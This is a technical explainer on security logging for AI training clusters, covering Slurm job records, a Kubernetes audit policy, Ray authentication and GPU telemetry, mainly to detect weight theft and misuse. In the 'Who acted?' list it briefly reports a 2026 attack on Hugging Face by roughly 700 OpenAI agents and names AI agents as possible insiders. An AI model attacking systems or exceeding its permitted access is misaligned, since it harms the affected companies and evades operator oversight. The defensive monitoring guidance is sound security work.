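# Security telemetry and logging for AI training clusters

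## What a training cluster records and which questions the records must answer

An AI training cluster is a large group of servers that work on one computation, usually training a single model. Each server, or node, holds several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. A dedicated high-speed network, the fabric, connects the GPUs of different nodes. All of these machines report on their own activity. Operators call this data telemetry and collect most of it to bill users or find broken parts. Security teams use the same data to detect, or reconstruct afterwards, model theft, tampering with training, and unauthorized use of the costly hardware.

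Telemetry takes three forms. A log is a record of one event, with a time and usually an actor, an action and a result. For example, a log might show that an account tried to sign in at 14:02 and succeeded. A metric is a number that software samples at intervals, such as the power a GPU draws, and it almost never identifies an account. A flow record summarizes a network conversation by its endpoints, ports, times and bytes but omits the content, so it can show that two terabytes went to some address but not what the data was.

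### One job, from login to checkpoint

In *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides scientific supercomputers into four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. A researcher's training job passes through all four.

The researcher first signs in to a login node, a shared server for preparing and launching work. The node is in the access zone, the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks. A log entry records the account, source address and time of the sign-in.

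The researcher then submits the job, which consists of a script and a request for a certain number of GPUs for a certain number of hours. The request goes to a scheduler such as Slurm, which assigns jobs to machines, or to an orchestrator such as Kubernetes, which starts, places and restarts containers (packages that combine a program with the software it depends on). Both run in the management zone, alongside the services that check identities, set clocks and store logs from the rest of the system. Ordinary users have no direct access to this zone. The scheduler's job record is probably the most useful single record in the cluster, because it links an account to a list of machines and a span of time.

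Training jobs run on the compute nodes, where the operating system can log each program that starts and monitoring software samples each GPU's utilization, memory, temperature and power. The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's motherboard, works independently of the operating system. It reports temperature, power draw and fan speed over a management network, even when the operating system is down.

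During training, the GPUs constantly exchange results over the fabric using remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between machines' memories without the operating system handling each packet. Guo and colleagues warn that such transfers may bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, and lose its protections. Monitoring inside the kernel misses them for the same reason. The remaining records are mostly byte counts from the network cards and switches. These counts are metrics and don't identify the actor behind a transfer.

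The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model in its current state, to the data storage zone. The storage system can log which account wrote each file, from which node and when, but a large model's checkpoint consists of many files because each GPU process saves its own piece, or shard. Some saves also don't go straight to shared storage. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a system that keeps frequent small updates in the memory of the node and a neighboring node. It sends complete copies to remote storage less often, and the remote storage log covers only those copies.

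A data transfer node in the access zone can later send the model elsewhere, which leaves a transfer log and, at the edge of the network, a flow record. According to Guo and colleagues, operators often leave conventional firewalls out of this path because they slow the traffic, so there may be no firewall log for an investigator to check. Relevant logs from all the zones go to a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects and searches logs and raises alerts. The SIEM may be outside the cluster.

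### What billing and repair records leave out

The first question is who was responsible for the recorded activity. A power reading identifies only a GPU in a particular slot of a particular server. To link it to a person, an analyst has to match the node and time against the scheduler's job record, which works poorly if the clocks are out of sync or two jobs shared the node. Even a good match identifies only an account, which someone else may have been using. Schedulers and data-moving services also act on users' behalf with their own privileges, so downstream logs may name the service instead of the user who made the original request.

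The records also usually omit a job's purpose, because billing requires only the account and the GPU-hours. The job's name doesn't reliably show its purpose, since the user chooses it. Containers make the purpose harder to determine because some auditing tools cannot inspect what runs inside them.

The records are also easy to alter. A troubleshooting log often sits on the machine it describes, where anyone who controls the machine can edit it. Guo and colleagues note that in a supercomputer, depending on configuration, "root" (full administrative power) on one compute node may amount to root on every system in the cluster. They also note that the node on which a shared file system is mounted usually enforces the file permissions, so a rogue machine that mounts the file system controls all the data in it. The user name in a file-access log is therefore only as reliable as the node that supplied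 it. Sending logs promptly to a separately administered SIEM limits the damage, because an intruder can't quietly rewrite entries that have already been sent, though they may still falsify new ones.

Ordinary security products fill few of these gaps. Vendors design most of them for laptops and single servers, and Guo and colleagues call it unreasonable to install forensic tools on every compute and storage node. Users also resist, because many value security only as long as it does not slow their work.

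### How AI data centers differ from scientific supercomputers

In July 2026 NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), that applies the four zones to AI data centers. It finds that the layout is much the same but the contents are rather different. The comment period closed on September 25, so the details may still change. The right-hand column of the table shows how the differences affect record-keeping.

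| Zone | Difference in an AI data center | Effect on the records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | A gateway handles requests to finished models; data transfer nodes bring in outside data, sometimes under a speed limit | Prompts, responses and transfers all become events worth logging |
| Management | Heavier duties in monitoring, anomaly detection and compliance, usually under a security operations center | More sources to collect and reconcile |
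| Computing | Dense accelerators of several makes, with direct links between those in a rack; Kubernetes alongside Slurm | Some traffic never crosses the fabric's switches; job records come in more than one format |
| Data storage | Object storage as the backbone, with two basic operations, PUT and GET | Entries describe objects stored and fetched, where a file system would log opens, reads and writes |

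Scale is the harder problem. Guo and Tomlinson write that new AI data centers are far larger than the largest scientific machines, and that their hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly. One failed node can halt a run that has lasted for weeks, so operators add software that detects faults, works around them and restarts from checkpoints. Guo and Tomlinson conclude in their draft that this complexity and speed pose "tremendous challenges" for monitoring, logging and real-time anomaly detection.

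MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf benchmarks, cites 419 failures in 54 days during Meta's training of its Llama 3 models on a cluster of about 16,000 accelerators. After each failure, a job stops without warning, nodes drop out, others may replace them, and an engineer may sign in at an unusual hour to investigate. An intrusion might produce many of the same signs. An alert for unexpected job stops would go off about eight times a day even with no attacker.

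Traditional audits do not help much here because they capture a single moment in a system that changes by the hour. Guo and Tomlinson want automated, real-time logging wherever data is touched, plus a chain of custody (an unbroken record of who handled the data) from its arrival to its influence on the model. They want both without slowing computation. Their draft gives few details on how to achieve this, and they acknowledge that the hardware and software around AI accelerators often lack sufficient monitoring today.

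### The investigator's questions

Someone who opens these records after an incident is trying to answer six questions.

- **Who acted?** The answer starts with an account and should end with a person or a program. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents among the possible insiders, and even their number can be hard to establish: a review of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face found roughly 700 of them where earlier accounts had one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).
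- **What code ran?** A job name is not enough. The investigator wants the exact program, its version and its settings.
- **On which machines?** The list may change during a run, as nodes fail and others replace them.
- **Which data did it touch?** This covers reading as well as writing, since a thief need not change anything.
- **Where did the data go?** It may have gone to another node, another account or out of the building.
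- **Can the record be trusted?** Someone may have altered it, and it may have had gaps from the start.

Logs alone may not be enough to answer these questions. For incidents that involve AI agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers also keep system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. Someone also has to read the records in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach.

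Which of the six questions matters most depends on the harm. If someone steals model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), an investigator mainly needs to know which data the thief read and where it went. Weights are an attractive target because they are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into training. A thief who has them needs only the model's architecture and modest computing power to run it without restrictions, according to RAND (2024), a US research organization. Weights run to terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice than the theft of an idea. But flow records from the main network cover only one of the ways out listed in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. The others are the separate management network and covert channels.

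Sabotage may not send any data out of the cluster, so records from the network's edge can be useless for investigating it. Investigators then need to know what code ran and on which machines. They also need to rule out a faulty GPU as the cause of a damaged model. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, and Guo and Tomlinson note that many defective chips escape manufacturing tests. An investigator who knows which machine did which part of the work can at least check whether the errors occur on particular machines or with particular code.

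When someone steals computing time, the GPU metrics may look normal because the chips are working as hard as they would on a legitimate job. The billing record contains the account and the hours, but nothing that links the job to an approved project.

Insider misuse is hard to detect because the insider has legitimate access, so the sign-in looks like any other. On January 29, 2026, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had uploaded more than two thousand confidential pages about Google's AI supercomputers to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Two thousand pages of documents take up far less space than a large model's weights, so an alarm for terabyte transfers would not have caught the uploads.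 Quite possibly no cluster telemetry would have caught them, if the documents never passed through a training machine.

### The example cluster

Many of these judgments depend on quantities, so we use a hypothetical cluster as an example. It has 2,048 nodes with 8 GPUs each, or 16,384 GPUs, about the size of the cluster in Meta's Llama 3 figures. Each GPU has one 400 Gb/s network port. The cluster trains a model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 2 TB.

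A full checkpoint is much larger, because a job that resumes after a failure needs more than the weights. Training computes with 2-byte numbers for speed, but those are too imprecise to accumulate very small changes, so the software keeps a 4-byte master copy of every weight. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, needs further data. Adam, a very common one, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients (the direction and size of the suggested change) and one of the squares of those gradients. Han and colleagues add these up as follows.

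| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | For one trillion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight for computation | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy of the weight | 4 | 4 TB |
| Two optimizer values | 8 | 8 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

The accounting goes back to *ZeRO* (2019), which counts 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter. Two of those bytes hold gradients, which the job can recompute and need not save, leaving 14 bytes for the checkpoint. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio, putting a checkpoint at at least seven times the size of the model stored at 2 bytes per parameter. MLCommons gives 15 TB for its one-trillion-parameter benchmark, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state, but its *Benchmark Suite Results* lists 18 TB for what seems to be the same class. The figures may differ because the one-trillion label is approximate. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* describes the class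 as 1.25 trillion parameters, which would make 18 TB equal to 14.4 bytes per parameter.

The 14-byte figure comes from common training recipes and can change. Some recipes in *M+Adam* (2026) store each optimizer value in 2 bytes. With 2-byte weights as well and no separate master copy, a checkpoint of the example model would shrink to about 6 TB.

How often these files appear is less certain. MLCommons uses a rule of thumb of 20 checkpoints between failures, which for 16,000 accelerators means 155 a day, or one every 9.3 minutes. At 14 TB each, the example cluster would write about 2.2 petabytes a day. In practice, checkpoints seem to reach shared storage less often. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) reports an 800-billion-parameter run that wrote one to shared storage every 40 minutes. At that rate the example cluster would write 36 a day there, or about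 500 TB. The data cover more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 training jobs and come from the storage vendor VAST, where Lockwood works. He attributes the lower rate to jobs saving often to disks inside the nodes and copying only some of those checkpoints to shared storage. If he is right, most checkpoints in such a cluster never appear in the shared storage system's log.

At its full speed of 50 GB per second, a 400 Gb/s port could move the 14 TB checkpoint to another node in 280 seconds and the 2 TB of weights in 40 seconds. If monitoring software reads the port's traffic rate once a minute, the weights could pass between two readings. A thief needs only the weights to run the model, so an alarm that triggers only after 14 TB has left the cluster would not detect their theft.

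## Recording who ran what: Slurm, Kubernetes and Ray

The software that starts jobs is the best place to find out who ran what code on which machines. Ray, a framework that spreads a Python program over many machines, often runs inside Slurm or Kubernetes. Slurm records jobs and Kubernetes records requests, and both normally attach a user name. Ray mostly keeps program output, and for most of its history it had no logins.

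### Slurm's job records

Slurm has three main programs, according to its developer, SchedMD. The controller, slurmctld, accepts jobs and decides where they run. On every compute node, slurmd waits for work, runs it and reports back. The optional slurmdbd writes accounting records to a database, which several clusters can share. The controller soon discards its records of finished jobs, after 15 minutes on Edmon's busy cluster at Harvard (*Store Job Scripts in Slurm Database*, 2019). An investigator who arrives days later therefore depends on the database.

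A new Slurm installation may keep no accounting records, because accounting storage is unset by default, according to Slurm's configuration manual. The resources Slurm tracks by default include processors, memory and energy but not GPUs. On a GPU cluster, an administrator has to turn on accounting and add GPUs to the list of tracked resources.

The manual for the reporting command, Slurm's *sacct*, lists more than a hundred fields. These matter most to an investigator:

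| Question | Fields | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who? | User, UID, Group, Account | "Account" is the project that pays, not the login |
| What code? | JobName, SubmitLine, WorkDir, Container | SubmitLine is the full command that submitted the job; Container is a path |
| Which machines? | NodeList, AllocTRES | The number of GPUs, but not which ones |
| When? | Submit, Start, End, Restarts | A restart through the queue resets the submit time |
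| What data? | MaxDiskRead, MaxDiskWrite, StdOut | Byte counts and the path of the output file, but no list of files read |
| What result? | State, ExitCode, FailedNode | For a cancelled job, State can include the ID of the user who cancelled it |

Without GPU numbers, the database can show that two jobs shared a node but not which of them was using a GPU that behaved strangely. An administrator at Stanford complained about this in Edmon's ticket and worked around it with a script that saved the controller's full description of each job as it started. The current field list still doesn't include GPU numbers.

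A job's submit time can lead an investigator to check the wrong day's sign-ins. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 figures, about eight a day, a long run that is requeued after each failure would usually show a submit time only hours old, even if the researcher first submitted it weeks earlier. The original submit time is still recorded, but the analyst has to request duplicate entries from sacct to see it. According to the manual, searches by node are also unreliable if nodes joined or left Slurm while jobs were running.

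Some fields are also editable after the job ends, including the user's comment and one of the exit codes. Only an administrator can set the AdminComment field, so it is a better place for an approval number. Slurm can also refuse jobs that lack a valid "workload characterization key", a label for grouping work across projects. If a site issues one key per approved project, every job record will link to a purpose, which billing data does not, but it is only the purpose that the user declared.

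### Keeping the script and the environment

A Slurm job record contains little information about the code that ran, but the AccountingStoreFlags option can add more. Its job_script value saves the batch script, the file of commands the user submitted. The job_env value saves the environment variables, the named settings the script inherited from the user's session. Other values save the user's comment and a free-text field. Slurm saves the submit line even without this option. Edmon asked for script storage because users came back with questions after the controller had discarded their jobs, and SchedMD added it in version 21.08. Only the job's owner and Slurm's operators or administrators can read a stored script.

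Slurm saves the batch script at submission, so later edits to the file on disk don't change the saved copy. But the script may be only a few lines that launch a Python program from a shared directory, and Slurm doesn't save that program. Interactive jobs have no batch script, so the field is empty for them.

Since version 22.05, Slurm has stored each distinct script only once. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the script's contents, and looks for it in its table of scripts. If the hash is there, the new job record points to the existing copy. If not, Slurm adds the script. Salk (2022), in *Size limit when using AccountingStoreFlags=job_script*, calculated that without this step, the database for a cluster at Ulm University would grow by about 14 GB a year, at 10,000 jobs a day and 4 kB per script. Deduplication also helps investigators, because all jobs that ran an identical script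 point to the same entry, while an altered script gets a new one.

The size limit for a batch script is 4 MB by default. It applies when the user submits the job, and the database has no separate limit. (A SchedMD developer wrote 4 GB in Edmon's ticket in 2021, but the current manual gives 4 MB.)

Environments deduplicate badly because they differ in small ways from one job to the next. Senator (2023), in *CI/CD load (300K jobs in under a day) + job env. bug*, reported that a faulty script at Los Alamos lengthened one variable at every submission. After some 300,000 jobs in under a day, the database had grown from about 10 GB to 82 GB, including 72 GB of environments. Edmon (2023), in *enabling job script archival*, recommended keeping scripts and dropping environments, which his team had hardly used.

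Security is another reason to follow Edmon's advice, because researchers often put access tokens in environment variables, and job_env would copy those into the accounting database. However, the stored environment also includes the name of the machine from which the user submitted the job, which investigators want. In a mailing-list exchange where Edmon (2024) repeated his warning about space, another administrator had noticed that this name seemed to disappear when a job finished. The controller's log can provide the name without storing the whole environment.

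### The address behind each request

Slurm's current manual lists a debugging flag called AuditRPCs, which makes the controller log the originating address, authenticated user and type of every incoming request. Bełzak (2025) suggested it on the Slurm mailing list as a way to find which service was flooding a controller with calls, but it suits security work just as well. SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf* lists the same flag for the database program, where it covers requests to read or change accounting data.

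The entry doesn't include a job number. To match it to a job, an analyst looks for a submission request by the job's user at the job's original submit time, and the address then gives the login node. The controller writes the entry before it processes the request, so the entry is evidence only of an attempt. Most debugging flags add messages only at the "verbose" logging level or above, so an administrator should confirm that the entries appear. Leaving the neighboring Network flag on is dangerous because it can write passwords and tokens into the log.

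### Growth, purging and lost records

Administrators who ask SchedMD for help with large databases usually run scientific clusters with very large numbers of jobs. Salk's database held about 100 GB after 5.4 million jobs, nearly all of it in the table of job steps (the separately launched parts of a job), and SchedMD replied that some sites have 100 to 300 GB. In *Job table size is causing DBD problems*, Peltz (2023) reported a database of almost 1 TB at Oak Ridge, with scripts and environments stored under version 21.08, before deduplication. A test upgrade on only six months of job data took 24 hours, and attempts to delete old records kept timing out. After his team removed the stored scripts and environments, the deletion finished within five hours.

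A training cluster should have much less trouble with database size. At Salk's average of roughly 20 kB per job, 300 jobs a day would add about 2 GB a year, so size is a weak reason for an AI developer not to store job scripts.

Slurm keeps job records indefinitely unless an administrator sets a purge period. Anyone who sets one should also check the archive options, because archiving is off by default, according to Slurm's database manual, and purging without it destroys the records. With archiving on, Slurm writes the old records to files that it can reload later. It saves these files in /tmp by default, which many systems clear automatically, so archives need a safer location.

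Before version 26.05, Slurm administrators could not delete old job scripts and keep the job records. In *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?*, Nielsen (2025) explained that his department at the Technical University of Denmark kept job records forever but wanted only about a week of scripts, and would probably store no scripts without a separate setting. Version 26.05, which Garey (2026) announced for SchedMD on May 26, added the settings PurgeJobScriptAfter and PurgeJobEnvAfter. Nielsen advises starting with a retention period as long as 2,000 days and shortening it gradually so that the first purge doesn't overwhelm the database.

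Administrators ask for script retention periods that suit user support. Senator (2023), in *PurgeJobEnvAfter PurgeJobScriptAfter needed*, wanted to keep scripts for two to four weeks, or eight weeks for some projects. A security team that learned of a theft six months after it happened would have the job record but not the script, unless someone had archived it.

When slurmdbd is down, the controller queues job records to send later, but it starts to drop messages once the queue is full, according to SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*. Administrators with direct database access can also erase fields from many jobs at once, as the Oak Ridge team did for good reasons. Sending the SIEM a copy of each job record from the controller, rather than from the database, covers both cases.

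### What Kubernetes logs, and a policy for a GPU cluster

Kubernetes groups containers into pods and places each pod on a node. Users and most Kubernetes components act on the cluster by sending requests to a central program, the API server, which can record them in an audit log. Kubernetes' *Auditing* notes that the server records nothing in this log until an administrator supplies an audit policy, a file of rules about what to record.

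An event can mark one of four stages. RequestReceived marks the arrival of a request. ResponseStarted applies only to long-running requests and means that the reply has begun, while ResponseComplete means that it has ended. Panic marks an internal failure of the API server. The policy also assigns one of four levels to each request:

| Level | Contents of the event |
| --- | --- |
| None | No event |
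| Metadata | User, time, action and object, without the contents of the request or reply |
| Request | Metadata and the body of the request |
| RequestResponse | Metadata and the bodies of the request and the reply |

The API server compares each request with the rules in order and applies the first that matches, so the order of the rules matters. A short policy for a GPU cluster might look like this:

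```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
omitStages: ["RequestReceived"]
rules:
  # 1. Credentials: log the access, not the contents
  - level: Metadata
    resources:
      - group: ""
        resources: ["secrets", "serviceaccounts/token"]
  # 2. Sessions and connections into pods
  - level: Metadata
    resources:
      - group: ""
        resources: ["pods/exec", "pods/attach", "pods/portforward"]
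  # 3. Workloads and their placement
  - level: RequestResponse
    verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete"]
    resources:
      - group: ""
        resources: ["pods", "pods/binding", "pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
      - group: "batch"
        resources: ["jobs", "cronjobs"]
      - group: "ray.io"
        resources: ["rayclusters", "rayjobs"]
  # 4. Changes to permissions
  - level: RequestResponse
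    verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete"]
    resources:
      - group: "rbac.authorization.k8s.io"
  # 5. Node heartbeats
  - level: None
    userGroups: ["system:nodes"]
    verbs: ["get", "update"]
    namespaces: ["kube-node-lease"]
    resources:
      - group: "coordination.k8s.io"
        resources: ["leases"]
  # 6. Everything else
  - level: Metadata
```

Rule 1 logs only metadata for Secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes keeps passwords, keys and tokens. The metadata is enough to show which account read which Secret and when. Request and reply bodies contain the Secrets' values in an encoding that anyone can reverse, so logging them would expose the credentials to anyone who could read the log or who stole an old backup of it. The rule also covers requests that issue new tokens to service accounts, the identities that programs use, because the replies contain those tokens.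 It comes first so that no later rule can log these bodies.

Rule 2 logs each session that a user opens inside a running container. It needs its own line because, according to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, a rule for "pods" doesn't match "pods/exec", the request that runs a command in a container. The rule lists no verbs because client programs can open a session in more than one way. KubeQuest, a study guide for a Kubernetes security exam, classes exec as a long-running request, so the start and end of a session produce separate events. If the user asks Kubernetes to run a single command, the event includes that command because it is part of the requested address. If the user asks for a shell, the event shows only that a shell started. Commands typed afterwards are session traffic rather than new requests, so recording them takes other tools.

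The third rule logs at the highest level because a workload's definition contains the most evidence: the container image, command, storage volumes and number of GPUs. It records the reply as well as the request because Kubernetes captures the request body before admission plugins run, and those plugins may add or change containers. The bodies also help link a training job to the researcher who created it. A researcher typically creates a Job object, and a controller then creates the pods under its own service account. The pod events therefore name the controller, but the pod's definition includes a reference to the researcher's Job. The "binding" requests show which node Kubernetes chose for each pod. A user who writes a token directly into a pod definition still exposes it in the log, so users should keep tokens in Secrets.

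Rule 4 records who gained which permissions. An intruder who wants lasting access may well change permissions, and these changes are rare enough to log in full.

Rule 5 reduces log volume by leaving out the nodes' heartbeats. Each node normally renews a small object every ten seconds to show that it is running. On the example cluster's 2,048 nodes, that is about 205 requests a second, which would produce 17.7 million events a day with almost no security value. For comparison, creating and placing one pod on every node produces 4,096 events. The rule covers only the nodes' own requests in the namespace (a named division of the cluster) that holds the heartbeats, so the same request from anyone else would still produce an event.

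Rule 6 catches whatever remains. Without it, requests that match no rule would leave no event.

The policy omits the RequestReceived stage because later stages repeat its information. But a cluster that relies on "blocking-strict" mode has to keep the stage, because in that mode the API server refuses a request if it fails to log the request's arrival.

Some fields in an event are more trustworthy than others. The API server authenticates the user name, but the client supplies the description of its own software and can forge every source address except the last in the list. Events can also be lost when the API server sends them to another system, because it batches them by default and drops events that arrive faster than the buffer can take them. The server keeps a running count of export errors, and a sudden rise should trigger an alert. On a rented cluster, the provider may operate the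 API server and therefore control both the audit policy and the log.

### Ray: output without an identity

A Ray cluster consists of worker nodes and a head node that coordinates them. The user's main program, the driver, launches tasks, which are function calls that can run on any suitable worker, and actors, which are longer-lived objects that keep their state between calls. In a fine-tuning run, for example, each GPU might have an actor that holds part of the model.

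Users normally submit work to Ray through its job interface, a web service on the head node. A submission consists of a command to run, a description of the packages and files it needs, and optional labels. Ray gives each submission an ID and records its status, start time and end time. The dashboard, a web page served from the head node, shows jobs, nodes, tasks and actors. Ray writes the output of tasks and actors to log files on the nodes where they ran, by default in a temporary directory. On Kubernetes, those files disappear with the pods unless whoever runs the cluster copies them elsewhere.

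None of these records has a field for an authenticated person. Ray's designers assumed that it would run on a closed network where everyone with access was a trusted developer. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign it named ShadowRay against Ray clusters that were open to the internet. The job interface ran commands for anyone who could connect, and the attackers used it to mine cryptocurrency and collect credentials. Oligo reported a second wave in November 2025.

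Without a login, Ray's logs recorded no owner for the company's own jobs or for the attackers'. A victim could read the attackers' command and the time it ran, but had no list of known users to check suspicious jobs against. The source address might still be in a flow record or in the log of a proxy in front of Ray, but on an internal network it could belong to a notebook server that fifty people share.

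According to Ray's guide to token authentication, Ray added the feature in version 2.52 and turned it on by default for local clusters in version 2.59 and for all clusters in version 2.61. Operators can still disable it, and Ray's design page, *Token Authentication*, still lists the default as "disabled". Checking the setting on each cluster is therefore safer than inferring it from the version number.

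The token blocks outsiders but doesn't identify anyone, because every node and client in a cluster shares it. Ray's security page adds that Ray has no access controls between developers on a cluster and that tokens don't replace a controlled network.

Kubernetes can supply the missing identity. According to Anyscale, the company behind Ray, KubeRay, which manages Ray clusters on Kubernetes, generates a separate token for each Ray cluster or Ray job and stores it in a Kubernetes Secret. If each researcher creates their own Ray cluster through Kubernetes, rule 3 above records who created the cluster and rule 1 records who fetched its token. These records narrow down who could have submitted a job, although a researcher can still pass the token to a colleague.

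Ray 2.55 and later can also use Kubernetes' own permission system to authenticate users. Each user then presents individual credentials instead of a shared token, which is better for a cluster that several people use. A successful login doesn't by itself put the user's name in Ray's job record, so an operator should still run a test job and check where, if anywhere, the name appears.

### The same job in three systems

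Suppose a researcher with the user name alee fine-tunes the example model on 64 nodes, or 512 GPUs. The program, finetune.py, reads a checkpoint and a dataset, runs for nine hours and writes a new checkpoint. The table shows what each system would hold if alee submitted the job there. It assumes that Slurm has script storage turned on, Kubernetes uses the policy above and Ray uses a shared token.

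| | Slurm | Kubernetes audit log | Ray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | User alee and the project that pays | alee on the request that created the Job; a controller on the 64 pod requests | None, unless alee added a label |
| Code | Submit line and batch script, but not finetune.py | Container image, command and arguments | Command, package list and working directory |
| Machines | 64 node names and a count of 512 GPUs | One binding event per pod, 64 in all | Nodes on the dashboard while the cluster exists; log files on each node |
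| Data | Working directory, output path and byte counts | Names of the attached volumes | Only what the program prints |
| Result | Completed, with exit code and times | Times of status updates, but not their contents | Succeeded, plus the program's output |

Slurm has the most complete record of the job as a whole, and Kubernetes has the best description of the software. Slurm, Kubernetes and Ray are all weak in the data row because none of them lists the files that finetune.py opened. If alee's job had also read a second model's weights, all three records could look the same apart from a larger byte count in Slurm.

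These systems are often nested. If Ray runs inside a Slurm job, Slurm records the user and the nodes, and Ray records the details of what ran on them. The operator can link the two sets of records reliably by copying the Slurm job ID into Ray's labels when the job starts. Otherwise an analyst has to match them by comparing node names and times.

### From a job number to a person

In Slurm, the search starts with the job number. Two jobs can share a number if an administrator resets the numbering, and sacct shows only the more recent one by default. The original submit time distinguishes them. The job record then gives a user name, and the controller's AuditRPCs entry gives the login node. The sign-in log on that node records the session and its source address. The organization's identity system can show which employee held the user name on that date and how they authenticated, for example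 with a hardware key.

That last step depends on well-kept records of user names. SchedMD notes that Slurm keeps its accounting records by user name but authenticates by numeric user ID, and that a given name should refer to the same person on every machine. If a departed employee's user name is reassigned to a new employee, years of job records become ambiguous. The organization needs a dated list of who held each name, kept for as long as the job records.

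Kubernetes audit events are easier to trace to a person if users sign in through the company's identity system, because the events can then contain the same name as the employee directory. If a team shares one configuration file containing an administrator's credentials, every event has the same user name, and only the last source address distinguishes one person from another. Even with individual accounts, an intruder using stolen credentials would appear in the records as the account's owner.

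### Gaps that all three share

Automated pipelines usually submit jobs under a shared service account, so the scheduler's record shows the pipeline and not the engineer who triggered it. The pipeline's own log can identify the engineer if it records both their name and the resulting job number. Kubernetes handles this more neatly through impersonation, in which the service signs in as itself and specifies the user it is acting for, so the audit event contains both names. In Slurm, the pipeline can pass the engineer's name to an administrator's tool that writes it to the job's AdminComment field.

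All three systems record how a program started, but the program may then fetch more code. A job may install packages, download a repository or load a Python file that someone edited an hour earlier. A container image can also change without notice, because a label such as "latest" may later point to different contents. An operator can require users to name images by digest, a hash of the contents, and can have each job record the exact version of its code at startup. A malicious job could falsify its own record, so better evidence comes from systems outside the job's control, such as the log of an internal package server that all downloads have to pass through, or the operating system's record of each program that started.

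Slurm and Kubernetes record when an interactive session starts and ends, but not the commands run during it. For example, Slurm records that a researcher held eight GPUs for three hours, and Kubernetes records that someone opened a shell. Session recording and process logs on the node capture the commands.

The last gap is work that bypasses the control plane. Someone with administrative power on a compute node can start a program there directly, so neither Slurm's controller nor the Kubernetes API server receives a request to log. Slurm has an add-on that refuses remote logins from users who have no job on the node and attaches permitted logins to their job. This blocks the usual way around the scheduler but doesn't constrain an administrator. The node's own process log would show the program, though an administrator on that node may be able to alter it. Comparing the scheduler's list of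 allocated nodes with hardware activity provides an independent check, because no recorded job accounts for heavy GPU use on an unallocated node.

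## Reading GPU counters as security signals

An operator needs readings from the GPUs themselves to check the scheduler's records against hardware activity. *GPUs, the next frontier for security professionals* (Gould, 2026) says that security software runs on the CPU and treats GPUs as "black boxes". Gould builds GPU monitoring for the vendor Stealthium and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but the available readings do come from tools for performance and repair.

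### From the chip to the metrics store

A GPU has sensors for power and temperature, and hardware counters for events such as busy cycles. On recent NVIDIA chips, the driver exchanges commands and status reports with the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on the GPU (*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025). The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) makes the driver's readings available to other programs, including the command-line tool nvidia-smi. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a background service on each node, gathers these readings, adds profiling counters and runs health checks. DCGM-Exporter publishes the results for a metrics store such as Prometheus to collect at regular intervals.

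To link a reading to a job on Kubernetes, DCGM-Exporter queries the kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on the node, to find which pod holds which GPU. It then adds the pod's name to the metrics, according to NVIDIA. On Slurm, administrators have to build this link themselves. Maret (2024), in *How do you guys track which GPU is used by which job?*, asked other Slurm users for a ready-made method and later tested a prolog, a script that Slurm runs before each job, to write a file mapping the job to its GPUs. Slurm's database doesn't store GPU numbers, so copies of these files are worth sending to the SIEM.

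AMD's tools work similarly. Its Device Metrics Exporter reads one small file per GPU and, according to AMD, labels every metric with the job, user and partition named there. AMD's *Slurm integration* warns that the variable CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES is empty on AMD hardware, so a site's own script must fall back on Slurm's list of GPUs or the metrics will have no job or user.

### What each group of readings can show

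Every reading that might point to misuse also has ordinary causes.

| Readings | Security question | Innocent causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processes and memory | Is an unknown program using the GPU? | Health checks; processes left over from a crashed job |
| Utilization | Is the GPU busy when it should be idle? | Diagnostics; tests after a repair |
| Compute-unit and memory activity | Has the kind of work changed? | A new model version; a switch from training to evaluation |
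| Power and temperature | Does the physical load match the reported utilization? | Power limits; cooling faults |
| NVLink and PCIe traffic | Is data entering or leaving the GPU at an odd time? | Checkpoints; data loading; exchanges between GPUs |
| Driver error codes | Is someone crashing GPUs or probing memory? | Program bugs; failing hardware; driver faults |
| Firmware and configuration | Has someone changed the GPU's software or protections? | Updates; repairs; resets that restore defaults |

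DCGM can report when a process ran on a GPU, how much memory and energy it used, and how many other processes conflicted with it. The number of conflicting processes helps establish whether two programs shared the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Feature Overview*, an administrator has to enable this recording before the job starts, so these figures aren't available for a job that ran without it.

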